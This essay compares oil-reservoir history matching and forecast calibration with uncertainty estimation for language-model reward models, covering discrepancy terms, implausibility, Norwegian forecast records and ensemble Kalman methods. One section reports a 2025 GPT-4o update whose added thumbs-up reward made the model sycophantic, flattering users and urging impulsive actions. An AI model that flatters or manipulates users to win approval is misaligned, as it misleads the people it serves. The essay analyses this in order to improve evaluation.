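Where no accurate model exists, the mismatch left after fitting is the next best evidence of model error. One of the approaches compared in Rammay, Elsheikh and Chen's *Identifiability of model discrepancy parameters in history matching* uses that mismatch to re-estimate the combined covariance of model and data error, then repeats the fit. Looking at the pattern of the mismatch first is sensible, because it may reveal a missing physical process that the engineer can add to the model. Enlarging the error covariance is a last resort, because it prevents overfitting to data the model cannot reproduce but doesn't correct the model itself.

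Evensen, who introduced the ensemble Kalman filter, treats the model's errors as further unknowns. Evensen (2018), in *Accounting for model errors in iterative ensemble smoothers*, replaces g(x) by g(x, q), where x holds the rock properties and q the errors, and updates both from the same data. In a one-dimensional test, the model is y = x + q. The prior for x has mean 1 and variance 1, and a measurement of y gives −1 with an error variance of 1. The Kalman formulas give these results:

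| | Model assumed perfect | Model error with variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of x after the update | 0 | 0.11 |
| Mean of q after the update | 0 | −0.22 |
| Predicted y | 0 | −0.11 |
| Variance of x after the update | 0.50 | 0.56 |

When the error term q is included, the update changes x less and leaves it more uncertain, but the prediction ends closer to the measurement because q accounts for part of the mismatch. Without q, x has to account for all of it, and Evensen warns that rock properties can then take unphysical values to compensate for something the model omits.

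Evensen's main practical concern is errors in the production rates. Engineers allow for these errors when they compare the rates with the simulator's output, but ignore them when they feed the same rates into the simulator as input. Companies often calculate each well's rate from allocation tables that they update only when they test the wells' output through a separator, sometimes years apart, so the errors between two tests are almost perfectly correlated. A perfectly correlated error is a constant bias, so averaging three years of monthly rates between tests would leave it as large as it is in a single month's rate.

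### The other method called history matching

Statisticians at Durham University use the name history matching for a different procedure, which Craig, Goldstein and colleagues developed for oil reservoirs in the 1990s. It looks for every choice of parameters that could give an acceptable match, and it builds model discrepancy into the definition of acceptable. Vernon, Goldstein and Bower (2014), in *Galaxy Formation*, write an observation z as

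z = f(x*) + ε + e

Here f is the simulator, x* its best parameters, ε the model discrepancy and e the measurement error. The simulator is usually too slow to try everywhere, so they run it at selected points and fit an emulator, a surrogate that also gives a variance for each prediction. The variance grows with distance from the points already simulated. The implausibility I of a choice x is then

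I²(x) = (z − E[f(x)])² / (Var[f(x)] + Var[ε] + Var[e])

where E[f(x)] and Var[f(x)] come from the emulator. Iskauskas, Vernon and colleagues (2022), in *Emulation and History Matching using the hmer Package*, suggest rejecting x when I exceeds 3. Their reason is that any continuous distribution with a single peak has at least 95% of its probability within three standard deviations of the mean.

Suppose a well produced 10 units and the emulator predicts 16 for some x, with standard deviations of 1 for the emulator, 1.5 for the discrepancy and 1 for the measurement. The variances add up to 4.25, so I = 6/2.06 = 2.9 and x survives. More simulations near x might confirm the prediction of 16 and cut the emulator's standard deviation to 0.2, which would raise I to 3.3 and rule out x. An engineer who believed the simulator was perfect would have rejected x from the start, with I = 4.2. If x survives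 a stage, it is therefore only "not yet ruled out", because the prediction may be good or the emulator may still be too uncertain to tell.

The search proceeds in waves, each of which simulates new points in the remaining region, fits more accurate emulators there and discards more of the region. Vernon and colleagues applied this to Galform, a model of galaxy formation with 17 uncertain parameters that takes about 20 hours per run. They compared its output with the observed number of galaxies at each level of brightness. In *The Parameter Space of Galaxy Formation*, Bower, Vernon and colleagues (2010) counted 16 parameters and calculated that a grid with five values for each would take about 100 billion runs. The emulator was about ten million times faster than Galform.

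| Wave | Runs of Galform | Outputs emulated | Parameter space remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 993 | 7 | 14.9% |
| 2 | 1,414 | 11 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 1,620 | 11 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 2,011 | 11 | 0.26% |
| 5 | 2,000 | None | 0.039% (stricter cutoff) |

None of the 993 runs in the first wave was acceptable. In the last wave, 306 runs passed the strictest cutoff of 2.5 and matched the observations better than anything the cosmologists had found before. The surviving region was tiny in volume but surprisingly long in some directions, much as the difference between two rock zones was left undetermined.

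These percentages depend on the size of ε, which is partly a matter of opinion. Vernon and colleagues estimated one component from simulations of 40 separate volumes of the universe and another by questioning a cosmologist about the model's known faults. Bower and colleagues drew artificial galaxy counts and judged which they would comfortably reject. They argue that leaving out ε would confine the search to an unjustifiably narrow region, and that later improvements to the simulator would make some discarded regions acceptable. It is also possible to set ε too high, since a large enough value makes everything acceptable.

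The search may also end with no parameter settings left, which Vernon and colleagues call a strong warning about the simulator or the data. ES-MDA can't end this way, because it returns as many members as it started with, however badly they fit. The Galform search was unlikely to rule out everything, though, because Bower and colleagues chose a tolerance that made their own earlier version of the model just acceptable. Formentin, Vernon and colleagues have since brought the approach back to oil reservoirs in *Accounting for Model Discrepancy in Uncertainty Analysis*. They warn that misjudging the discrepancy exposes decision-makers to biased and overconfident forecasts.

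A developer could apply the implausibility test to a reward model without an emulator, because computing the model's predictions takes little compute. Suppose annotators compare 400 pairs of a short, correct answer and a long, wrong one, and choose the correct answer 70% of the time, while one ensemble member predicts 60%. The sampling error is 2.3 percentage points. If the developer allows another 3 points for discrepancy, the implausibility I is 2.6 and the member is kept, but with no allowance I is 4.4 and the member is ruled out. Finding every acceptable set of weights would be harder, because the galaxy emulators used at most ten parameters each and even a linear reward head has thousands.

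### Rejecting a prior before fitting

Before fitting anything, engineers can look for problems by drawing models from the prior, simulating the past and checking whether the real production record looks like one of the simulated ones. If it doesn't, fitting is premature.

Fang, Gong and Caers (2022), in *Data-Driven Model Falsification and Uncertainty Quantification for Fractured Reservoirs*, compared 1,000 simulated models with measurements from an offshore field in China's Bohai basin, where oil flows through natural fractures. They had tried to include every uncertainty they could think of, from the density of the fractures to the properties of the fluids. Even so, the simulated pressures at one well never came near the measured ones, and the simulated gas rate at another well followed a different trend from the measured rate.

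Fang and colleagues then revised the prior three times. The simulated pressures were most sensitive to fracture width, and models with wide fractures came closest to the record, so they first extended the allowed range of widths. That helped, but the recorded pressures at two wells still fell outside the simulated range. Next, they let permeability fall as reservoir pressure dropped, a mechanism they had originally left out. Finally, they weakened the supply of pressure to two wells, partly by redrawing faults whose positions they had treated as certain. After that, a statistical test for outliers no longer rejected the prior.

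Checking measurements one at a time can miss a conflict with the prior. For one well in the Bohai field, the pressure record looked normal in the two main patterns of variation and abnormal only when Fang and colleagues added a third. Suppose, more simply, that two readings each have a prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.95. Values of 1.5 and −1.5 are each unremarkable, but their difference of 3 is 9.5 times its prior standard deviation (0.32).

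Fang and colleagues note that synthetic tests bypass this check, and that engineers on real fields commonly patch a failing prior without publishing that they did so. Their own final check calls for some caution, because they used the production record both to decide what to change and to judge how well the fitted models matched. The record was therefore no longer an independent test of the revised prior.

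A developer can run the same check on reward models. If the prior gives scores a standard deviation of 10, about three quarters of random pairs get a predicted preference of more than 99% for one response. Annotators disagree too often for that prior to be plausible. A standard deviation of 0.1 also fails the check, because it makes nearly every choice close to a coin toss.

However, recorded comparisons cannot separate the wide and narrow priors in the earlier example about correctness and length, so both would pass or both would fail. In *Using history matching for prior choice*, Wang, Nott and colleagues (2016) get around this by asking an expert which hypothetical results would be plausible, then using implausibility to discard priors that conflict with the answers. The search can reject every prior of the chosen type.

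No one has to collect the hypothetical data. After fitting, about a fifth of the wide ensemble's members predict that at least 90% of people would choose a long, wrong answer over a short, correct one. Most people who have worked with annotators would call that prediction absurd. A prior chosen to match their judgement would have a better-founded width than one set by random seeds, though it would still rest on opinion, as the discrepancy in the galaxy study does.

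### What could serve as a discrepancy term for reward models

Annotators' biases are the easiest to write down. Suppose people choose longer answers more often than they would on reflection. A developer could add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′) + b · [l(y) − l(y′)])

where l is length and b is the bias. The term belongs to the choice and not to the quality of the answer, so the developer would leave it out when using r as a reward. An engineer faces a different decision, because a persistent error in the simulator will affect the forecast too and has to stay in.

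The new term creates the same difficulty as Evensen's q. If r also gives length a weight w_l, the comparisons determine only w_l + b. Suppose that sum is 1.25, and the priors have mean zero and variances of 1 for w_l and 0.25 for b. The best estimates are w_l = 1 and b = 0.25, and w_l keeps a variance of 0.2 however many comparisons there are. Without the bias term, the ensemble members' estimates of w_l would converge on 1.25. The developer could cut the variance from 0.2 to about 0.04 by collecting about 50 careful labels on pairs that differ only in length, from people who can set aside a bias toward length, if those labels really were unbiased.

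Errors inherited from a shared pretrained model are harder to describe in advance, as the differences between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models suggest. One option is to adapt the method of Rammay and colleagues. A developer could train a small and a much larger reward model on the same comparisons, score thousands of new responses with both, and extract the main patterns in the differences between their scores. Those patterns would give the small model an error term of roughly the right shape, but would miss any mistake the large model also makes. Yang and colleagues use a neural network to represent the discrepancy of a physical model. This avoids choosing a shape for the error but requires data that distinguish the network's contribution from that of the ordinary parameters.

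The preference formula itself may also be wrong. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% and A to C 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two figures imply 84% for the third. The model's best fit is about 60%, 60% and 70%, which misses every figure by ten points. An ensemble trained on plenty of such data would agree on these predictions almost perfectly. Unlike the length bias, this error is detectable in the ordinary comparisons, because with 400 comparisons per pair each miss is about four times the sampling error.

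These figures can arise even if each person's preferences are consistent. This happens if 60% of people rank the responses A > B > C, 20% rank them C > B > A, 10% rank them C > A > B, and 10% rank them B > C > A.

### One reward for people who disagree

The models in a reservoir ensemble all describe the same body of rock, but reward models learn from annotators who may want different things. Liu and colleagues include this difficulty in their research agenda for statisticians. If annotators do want different things, it is not obvious what an ensemble of reward models is uncertain about.

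Pooling everyone's choices produces a definite score, but perhaps not one anybody intended. Suppose 60% of people rate response A two points above B, while the other 40% rate B five points above A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group chooses A 88% of the time and the second less than 1% of the time. A therefore wins 53% of the pooled comparisons, and the fitted model puts it 0.12 points ahead. But averaged over people, B is ahead by 0.8 points. Once a preference is strong, making it stronger barely changes how often people choose the response they prefer, so the pooled fit gives the second group too little weight if the goal is the average.

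The ranking can also depend on which other responses the annotators saw. When every pair appears equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their total wins, because the best fit makes each response's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst and 40% rank them B, C, A, with no noise. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C. B has more wins in total, so it gets the highest score even though most people prefer A. Without C in the dataset, A would come first. Ensemble members trained on resampled versions of a large dataset would all score B highest, because resampling doesn't change which responses were compared.

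The reservoir analogy can still hold if the developer first decides whose preferences count and how to combine them. For example, "the average rating among adult users, each weighted equally" is a definite quantity, so an ensemble's estimate of it can be right or wrong. But that decision is a value judgment, which the developer can't settle by collecting more comparisons.

The alternative is to fit a separate reward for each group, or for each annotator if there are enough labels. The spread between those rewards measures disagreement among people, so a variance penalty on it no longer guards against errors. If 60% of people rate a response at 3 and 40% rate it at −1, the mean is 1.4 and the variance is 3.84. A penalty with λ = 0.5 lowers the score to −0.52, so a bland response that everyone rates at 1 would win. That may be fair, but it is a judgement about how to treat a dissatisfied minority.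 A developer who trains several ensemble members for each group can measure the spread within groups separately from the spread between them. The spread within a group shrinks as labels accumulate, at least where the labels are informative, while the spread between groups remains as long as people disagree.

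## The record in practice: oil production forecasts and deployed reward models

An engineer who sets the prior too narrow or leaves out some physics may find out only when the field starts producing. Norway has a useful record of such outcomes because companies there must give the state a production forecast with a range before they develop an offshore field. For deployed reward models, the clearest evidence comes from a developer's own descriptions of failures.

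### Forecasts for new oil fields

Each Norwegian forecast gives a mean, a low estimate and a high estimate. Production should have a 10% chance of falling below the low estimate and a 10% chance of exceeding the high one, so 80% of outcomes should fall between them. The forecasts are confidential, but the regulator, then called the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, let researchers use them without naming fields or companies. *Production Forecasting* (2020), by Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues, was the first public comparison of these ranges with the fields' actual production.

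The study started with 56 oil fields that companies had approved between 1995 and 2017. Norwegian projects of that period began production 202 days late on average, so the study shifted each forecast to start in the year production actually began. Thirty-two fields had usable forecast ranges for the first four years. Only ten of them produced within the range, and 19 fell below the low estimate. If the ranges had been calibrated and the fields independent, the chance of ten or fewer fields landing within their ranges would have been about three in a billion.

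*Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022) repeated the comparison with 71 fields, 66 of which had produced for at least four calendar years.

| Production after four years | Calibrated forecasts | 32 fields (2020) | 66 fields (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low estimate | 10% | 59% | About 40% |
| Below the central estimate | About 50% | 84% | Almost 70% |
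| Inside the range | 80% | 31% | About 50% |

Part of the gap between the two studies probably comes from how they obtained the four-year ranges. Bratvold and colleagues fitted a distribution to each year's forecast and added the yearly variances, which is correct only if the errors in different years are independent. But a poor reservoir usually produces less than forecast every year. If the errors in four equally uncertain years were perfectly correlated, the correct range would be twice as wide as this method gives. Nesvold and Bratvold mostly used the companies' own ranges for cumulative production, which avoids the problem, so their figure of about 50% is the better estimate.

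Production in the early years averaged roughly 80% of the mean forecast. Nesvold and Bratvold lowered every forecast to remove this shortfall, but the share of outcomes inside the range hardly changed. Fewer fields fell below the range, but the number above it rose by about as much. If the errors are normally distributed, an 80% range that contains only half the outcomes is about half as wide as it should be. In the earlier example of a ten-member ensemble, a correlation of 0.8 between the members' errors had much the same effect.

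Older Norwegian guidelines did not specify which probabilities the low and high estimates should represent, which weakens the record. If companies meant their ranges to contain only half of all outcomes, a hit rate of 50% would be about right. But that would not explain why many more fields fell below the range than above it, and the shortfall from the mean does not depend on how the range is defined.

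The average shortfall disappeared after about ten years of production. By then, companies had abandoned some disappointing fields and invested more in the good ones, so later production is a poor test of the original plan. *An analysis of gas production forecasts on the NCS* (Yogachandran, 2021) found the same optimism and overconfidence in gas forecasts for 40 fields on the Norwegian continental shelf, again worst in the early years.

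The forecasts have not clearly improved over time. Bratvold and colleagues found that the smoothed shortfall nearly vanished for fields approved around 2008 but was as large for those approved in 2017 as for those approved in 1996. They had only one to three years of production for the newest fields, and forecasts tend to miss most in the early years, which may make the recent worsening look larger than it is. But Nesvold and Bratvold used four years of production for every field and also found a worsening trend. Meanwhile, the yearly number of papers on probabilistic production forecasting grew more than sevenfold. In *Decisions under uncertainty*, slides for a 2024 meeting, Stordal wrote "We do not seem to learn" after listing overestimated volumes and narrow ranges among the industry's biases.

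### Causes other than the reservoir model

A new field has no production history to match, so its forecast comes straight from the prior. The Norwegian record for new fields is therefore mainly evidence about priors and about what companies chose to report, and it does not test history matching.

Ensemble Kalman methods also arrived too late to influence many of the forecasts. Haugen, Naevdal and colleagues (2008), in *History Matching Using the Ensemble Kalman Filter on a North Sea Field*, believed theirs was one of the first published applications of the filter to real production data. They used five years of production data and a model with about 45,000 active cells. Nesvold and Bratvold say that forecasters often, but not always, simulate 100 or more reservoir models. They did not know which methods produced each forecast, so their data cannot show whether ensembles did better than a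 single model with a rough range around it.

In a second paper, *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias* (2022), Nesvold and Bratvold separated the effect of late starts from that of shortfalls after production began. They discounted production at 8.5% a year, so a barrel pumped later counted for less. Over the first four years, the fields delivered 30.6% less discounted production than forecast. Without the late starts, the loss would have been 23.7%. Late starts therefore account for about 23% of the lost value, and problems after the start account for the rest.

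Those later problems include slow drilling, equipment that was less reliable than planned, and mistakes about the rock. In their paper on debiasing, Nesvold and Bratvold had attributed the shortfalls after the start mainly to poor understanding of the subsurface, but the data do not separate the causes well enough to support that.

Incentives may matter too. A team that wants approval for its project gains from a high forecast, especially when oil is cheap and the project looks marginal. Bratvold and colleagues found more optimism after periods of low oil prices. The price explained 5% of the variation in optimism in the same year, but 57% with a three-year delay. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they compared the price with a smoothed curve, which has few independent points over 22 years, and they tried four delays. Nesvold and Bratvold found that the price before each investment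 decision did not predict the results of individual fields.

In that test, Nesvold and Bratvold trained several machine-learning models to predict which forecasts would be poor. The models used 16 features, including the price, the field's size, the complexity of the reservoir and the number of appraisal wells relative to the field's area. When tested on fields left out of the training, every model did worse than predicting the average.

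With 66 fields, a correlation below about 0.24 would not be statistically significant, so the tests may have missed modest effects. If difficult geology were the main reason for bad forecasts, though, they should probably have detected it. The two measures of reservoir quality showed the strongest evidence of an effect, with p-values near 0.01. But with 16 independent features, at least one would reach that level by chance about 15% of the time, and the regulator updates its descriptions of reservoir quality after production begins.

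Project teams could not identify the poor forecasts either. In a 2011 study by Nandurdikar and Wallace, teams rated 75% of their own forecasts as good or excellent. Nesvold and Bratvold point out that production fell short of these forecasts just as it did of the lower-rated ones.

### Fields that already had a production history

Redevelopment projects are closer to a test of history matching, because a company planning new wells or more injection at a producing field can first fit its models to years of data. Across 32 such projects on the Norwegian shelf, the forecasts were still optimistic and overconfident. Total production was 8.3% below the mean forecasts, which cost about 102 billion kroner in revenue at 2019 values. The forecasts were less biased than those for new fields, and slightly better for fields that had produced for longer before the decision.

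We would expect this if production data improve a forecast, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from history matching. A producing field also has working equipment and crews who know how long a well takes to drill, so its forecast has fewer ways to go wrong. The number of years is also a crude measure of the information in a record, as Tinni's work on water breakthrough suggests.

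The remaining overconfidence is more troubling for the petroleum template, because those forecasters had the kind of data that history matching needs. It may have arisen because redevelopment changes the wells or the injection plan. As in the two-zone reservoir, a good match to the old wells may be little help in predicting a new one, and an engineer who relied on it would have stated too narrow a range. Incentives may also explain the overconfidence, since redevelopment projects compete for money too.

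To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare the ensemble's forecast, the forecast the company reported and the eventual production. The history matching was not at fault if the ensemble's range was wide and the company reported a narrow one, but it might have been if both ranges were narrow.

Several companies usually share the licence for a Norwegian field, and they already exchange some of the files that such a comparison would need. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Ensemble data* (2024) describes a guideline on which ensemble data these partners should share and in what format. An industry working group wrote the guideline in 2023 because the amount of data shared varied widely between licences. It is meant to help partners take part in decisions, but the same files would also let a researcher score the ensembles years later, if the partners kept them.

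### Correcting forecasts by their track record

If forecasts miss in the same direction for decades, a company can correct the next one without knowing why they missed. Reference class forecasting estimates the outcome of a new project from the outcomes of similar past projects. Nesvold and Bratvold tried three versions of this method on the Norwegian fields.

The simplest correction uses only the company's mean forecast and multiplies it by three factors to get a new low, mean and high estimate. For the second to fifth years of production, the factors were about 0.3 for the low estimate, 0.7 to 0.9 for the mean and 1.1 to 1.3 for the high. A mean forecast of 10 million cubic metres would become about 8 million, with a range from 3 to 12 million. Most of the extra width is on the low side. Pipes and processing equipment limit how far production can exceed the plan, but nothing comparable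 limits a shortfall.

A more detailed correction multiplies each of the company's three estimates by its own factor, which preserves any information in the range. The remaining version makes little use of the company's forecast. It averages the production curves of 19 abandoned Norwegian fields, giving more weight to fields of similar size, and multiplies the result by 0.4 and 1.6 to get the low and high estimates. Nesvold and Bratvold call it a "zero-skill" forecast, although it uses the company's estimate of the total recoverable oil.

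All three greatly reduced both biases. In tests on fields left out of the fitting, the two corrections removed the average optimism, and about 80% of outcomes fell inside the new ranges. On a score that combines accuracy with the width of the range, the companies' original forecasts did worse than the zero-skill forecast, and their corrected forecasts did only slightly better than the zero-skill forecast.

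The correction that used the company's range was no better than the one that used only the mean, so the range added almost nothing to the mean forecast and the industry's record. A developer can run the same test on an ensemble of reward models by comparing intervals based on the members' spread with intervals of the same width for every response. If the same-width intervals do just as well on new human labels, the spread is not worth computing as a measure of uncertainty.

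Petutschnig (2019), in *An analysis of the petroleum industry's inability to deliver on early production*, corrected the Norwegian forecasts with Bayes' rule. The record of past fields supplies the prior, and the company's forecast counts as a noisy signal about the outcome. On average, the result had a lower mean and a greater variance than the original forecast. If signal and outcome have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, then

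remaining standard deviation = σ · √(1 − ρ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of outcomes in the reference class. With ρ = 0.6, the forecast removes only a fifth of that standard deviation, however narrow a range the company states. The width comes from measured errors, which neither random seeds nor a geologist's judgment can offer.

A record of past forecasts helps correct new ones only while the errors stay similar. Random splits of the data mix old and new fields, so Nesvold and Bratvold also fitted the corrections to fields that started between 1995 and 2013 and tested them on fields that started later. The corrected ranges were much better than the originals, but average production still fell well short of the corrected means, and too many fields produced less than the low estimate. Time mattered more than size here, since corrections fitted to small fields worked well on large ones.

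This problem is harder for reward models. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gap between proxy and gold scores grew with the amount of search. A developer who measures the error after light training and uses it to correct for heavier training should expect the correction to be too small.

### Two learned rewards that failed in use

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

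The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

An invented example shows how this can happen without either reward changing. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs reward gives the honest answer 0 and the flattering one 1. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.80 to 0.52. With equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 0.70 to 0.50. The flattering answer scores higher whenever the primary reward has less than 62.5% of the weight.

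An ensemble of reward models trained on thumbs ratings would probably not have revealed the problem. If users tend to approve of flattery, every member could predict this correctly, and the spread of predictions would be small. The mistake was treating immediate approval as a measure of quality, which is a form of model discrepancy. The two kinds of reward disagreed about the flattering answer in the example, but a weighted sum hides such disagreement. A developer could record how often the two rewards rank a pair of responses in opposite orders, and have people read a sample of those pairs before changing the weights.

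OpenAI's checks before the release also relied partly on users' approval. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that offline evaluations missed the problem and that some testers felt the model was slightly "off". The company went ahead because of positive results from A/B tests, which compare how users respond to two versions. Those tests probably measured much the same short-term approval that the new reward had encouraged, so they were weak evidence that the reward was right and less independent of it than the testers' vaguer impressions.

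The other failure was harmless and took longer to trace. Beginning with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models put more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes the habit partly to training for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The company had unknowingly given high rewards to such metaphors during that training. The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality.

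Even a tiny reward error can have this effect. Under the usual objective with τ = 0.1, overrating a phrase by 0.23 points makes it ten times as likely, relative to a correctly scored alternative. In the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.23 points means people would prefer the response only 56% of the time, so a reviewer who compared a few pairs would see nothing unusual.

The habit can also reinforce itself if developers reuse the model's answers as training examples or preference data, because the next model then learns from text that already contains more goblins. Production data from an oil field do not pick up the engineer's mistakes in this way. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, but a reward that overrated confident wrong answers by the same 0.23 points would be much harder to notice.

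### A record that could test reward models

Accounts of failures can't show how often learned rewards go wrong, because they leave out the updates that went as expected. The Norwegian database is more informative because it also includes successes and the companies stated their ranges before they knew the outcome.

A developer could build a similar record. Before each update, it would use the reward models to predict how often people will prefer the new model's answers to the old one's, with an 80% interval. After training, people would compare the two models' answers to a random sample of real prompts. With 400 comparisons, the measured preference rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, which the developer would have to allow for when scoring the interval. The record should include updates that the developer abandoned, or the hit rate will look too good.

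The choice of outcome matters as much as the interval. If the people in the test had given GPT-4o's answers a quick thumbs-up, the sycophantic update would have counted as a success. The outcome therefore has to be measured using a source that the reward model was not trained on, such as reviewers who check the facts, or users whom the developer surveys again a few weeks later. OpenAI said after the rollback that it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

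It would also help to keep each member's prediction, the version of the preference data and the KL divergence reached in training. A researcher could later use the predictions to test other aggregation rules, and the KL divergence to check whether the errors grow with the amount of search. Without each member's prediction, nobody could tell whether a bad forecast came from the ensemble or from the person who summarised it, which is the problem with the Norwegian data.

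One forecast per update would be too few to check calibration. Willison (2025), writing about OpenAI's explanation, notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch a year earlier. With five forecasts, a developer could hardly distinguish calibrated 80% intervals from intervals that are right only half the time. With 32 independent forecasts, the expected numbers of hits would be about 26 and 16, which are much easier to tell apart. A developer could reach 32 sooner by making separate forecasts for, say, medical questions, coding and emotional conversations, but an error that affects all of them would make 32 such forecasts less informative than 32 independent ones.

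Bratvold and colleagues contrast oil companies with weather forecasters, whose seven-day forecasts are now as accurate as five-day forecasts were 22 years earlier. Weather forecasters see the results of their forecasts every day and score them. An oil company waits years for each outcome, and by then the people who made the forecast have often moved to other jobs. A developer can collect human judgments within days of finishing an update, so it could revise its correction factors far more often than an oil company can. Someone outside the team that wants to release the update should hold the forecasts and score them.

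## Trials of ensemble Kalman methods on neural networks

No published study appears to have fitted a reward model with an ensemble Kalman method. Researchers have tried these methods on other neural networks since 2018, mostly for training and only occasionally to measure uncertainty. The closest work on rewards is *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, which uses an extended Kalman filter. That filter stores a mean and a covariance matrix instead of an ensemble, and it computes derivatives directly instead of estimating them from differences between ensemble members.

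### A Kalman filter on a small reward model

The reward models in *Subspace Inference* were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The method first trains a network on eight comparisons and extracts 200 directions from the path the weights take. The filter then tracks uncertainty along only those directions as 60 more comparisons arrive one at a time.

A run of the filter took 12 minutes, against 355 for a Laplace approximation and 780 for MCMC on the last layer, because the filter uses each comparison once and never retrains on old ones. This speed would help a developer who collects labels continuously, even though gradients are available. The filter also predicted new labels well. In one test, five models drawn from its posterior reached a log-likelihood of −0.22 (0 would be perfect), while five separately trained networks reached −0.52. With 100 of each, the gap was smaller,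 at −0.26 against −0.31.

The 200 directions are a weakness. With a linear head, training on eight comparisons can move the weights in at most eight directions, and the data vary along all of them. The filter would therefore assign no uncertainty to anything the comparisons left out. A network with hidden layers is less restricted but probably has a similar tendency. Random directions avoid the problem, and in the study they did at least as well once there were enough of them. The width of the prior came from a search over settings, and the results were sensitive to it.

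### Ensemble Kalman inversion as a way to train networks

In *Ensemble Kalman Inversion*, Kovachki and Stuart (2018) proposed training networks without gradients. They treated the network as the simulator, its weights as the rock properties and the labels as the production data, and applied the Kalman update repeatedly to the same data. After adding some techniques from gradient training, they reported competitive results on dense, convolutional and recurrent networks. They wanted a method that is easy to run in parallel and produces one good network.

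Ensemble collapse does no harm for that purpose. In the two-zone reservoir, ten passes with the original error variance would cut the variance of the sum to 0.01, about a tenth of the correct value. The spread then depends on how many passes the engineer ran. *The Ensemble Kalman Inversion Race* (Gjini, Morzfeld and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls ensemble Kalman inversion unsuitable for uncertainty quantification. ES-MDA avoids this problem by enlarging the error variance at each pass.

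Gjini and colleagues compared several variants on simplified models of the atmosphere, some of which contained a neural network. They counted the simulations that each variant needed to reach a set accuracy. No variant needed the fewest in every test, though two stood out for working without an informative prior. They left out ES-MDA because it needs more tuning. These counts provide little evidence about which method would give a reward model the right spread.

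Perezhogin, Adcroft and Zanna (2026) report a larger application in *Calibration of a neural network ocean closure for improved mean state*. They adjusted a network that represents eddies too small for a coarse ocean model to resolve, changing only the last layer and one scaling coefficient, 14 numbers in all. In the simpler of two test oceans, they used 100 ensemble members and ten iterations. Errors in the average state and its variability fell by factors of 1.7 to 3.3 compared with a model without such a network. Here too the ensemble shrank towards a consensus, and the method produced a better network but no estimate of its uncertainty.

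Unlike a chaotic ocean simulation, a reward model has useful derivatives that are easy to compute. A forward run and backpropagation together take about as much computing as three forward runs, and they give the slope in every direction. An ensemble of 100 needs 100 forward runs to estimate slopes in 99 directions. Kalman inversion might still suit a developer who wants to set a handful of numbers, such as the weights of several rewards in a sum, based on how language models behave after training. Like the ocean problem, this one has few unknowns and a process that takes a lot of computing and that nobody can differentiate. But 100 members and ten iterations would mean 1,000 training runs, which is realistic only for very small models.

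### The span of the starting members

A basic Kalman update moves each member by a combination of the members' deviations from their average, so one hundred members can move in at most 99 independent directions, regardless of the data. *The Fundamental Subspaces of Ensemble Kalman Inversion* (Qian and Beattie, 2025) shows that, in linear problems, the misfit shrinks in proportion to 1/√k after k passes along directions that the members cover and the data measure, but never changes along measured directions that the members do not cover.

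For a reward head with 4,096 weights, 99 random directions contain on average only 2.4% of the squared length of the change needed to fit the comparisons, so the ensemble would fit badly. Its spread would also be too small. If the comparisons accurately measure 200 directions, they determine all 99 of the combinations available to the members. Every member then gives the same score to any given answer, including the long, wrong answer that no comparison tested.

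Inflation can't move the ensemble out of its starting span, because it stretches the deviations without changing their directions, as Che, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Enhancing Exploration in Ensemble Kalman Inversion via Covariance Inflation and Projected Dropout*. Localization can do so in a reservoir, but it needs distances, which network weights don't have. Che and colleagues instead set random entries of the deviations to zero, run the model again on the altered members and keep only the responses that the original members could not have produced, which lets the ensemble's average leave the span. For linear problems, they prove that the expected misfit falls exponentially to its minimum. However, the correction moves only the average, so it improves the fit but the ensemble still represents no uncertainty outside its starting directions. They tested the method on ill-conditioned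 linear systems, 100-dimensional benchmarks and a fluid-flow problem, but not on a neural network.

A cruder kind of dropout also changes the spread. It zeroes a random fraction ρ of the entries in the deviations and divides the resulting covariance by 1 − ρ. On average, this preserves every variance and multiplies every covariance between different weights by 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.2, real and accidental correlations both shrink by a fifth, whereas distance-based localization at least gives a reason to trust some correlations more than others.

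A simpler remedy for a linear head on fixed features is to use more ensemble members than weights. Five thousand members with 4,096 weights each require storing about 20 million numbers, or 80 megabytes. For a whole network of 7 billion weights, five thousand members would require 35 trillion numbers. The span limit is therefore a serious obstacle for full reward models but a minor one for linear heads.

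### Updates for yes-or-no data

*Subspace Inference* models an annotator's choice as a measurement with Gaussian error and a fixed error variance of 0.07. But a choice between two responses has variance p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first. This is 0.25 when both are equally likely to be chosen and about 0.01 when one is chosen 99% of the time, so no fixed value is right for every pair.

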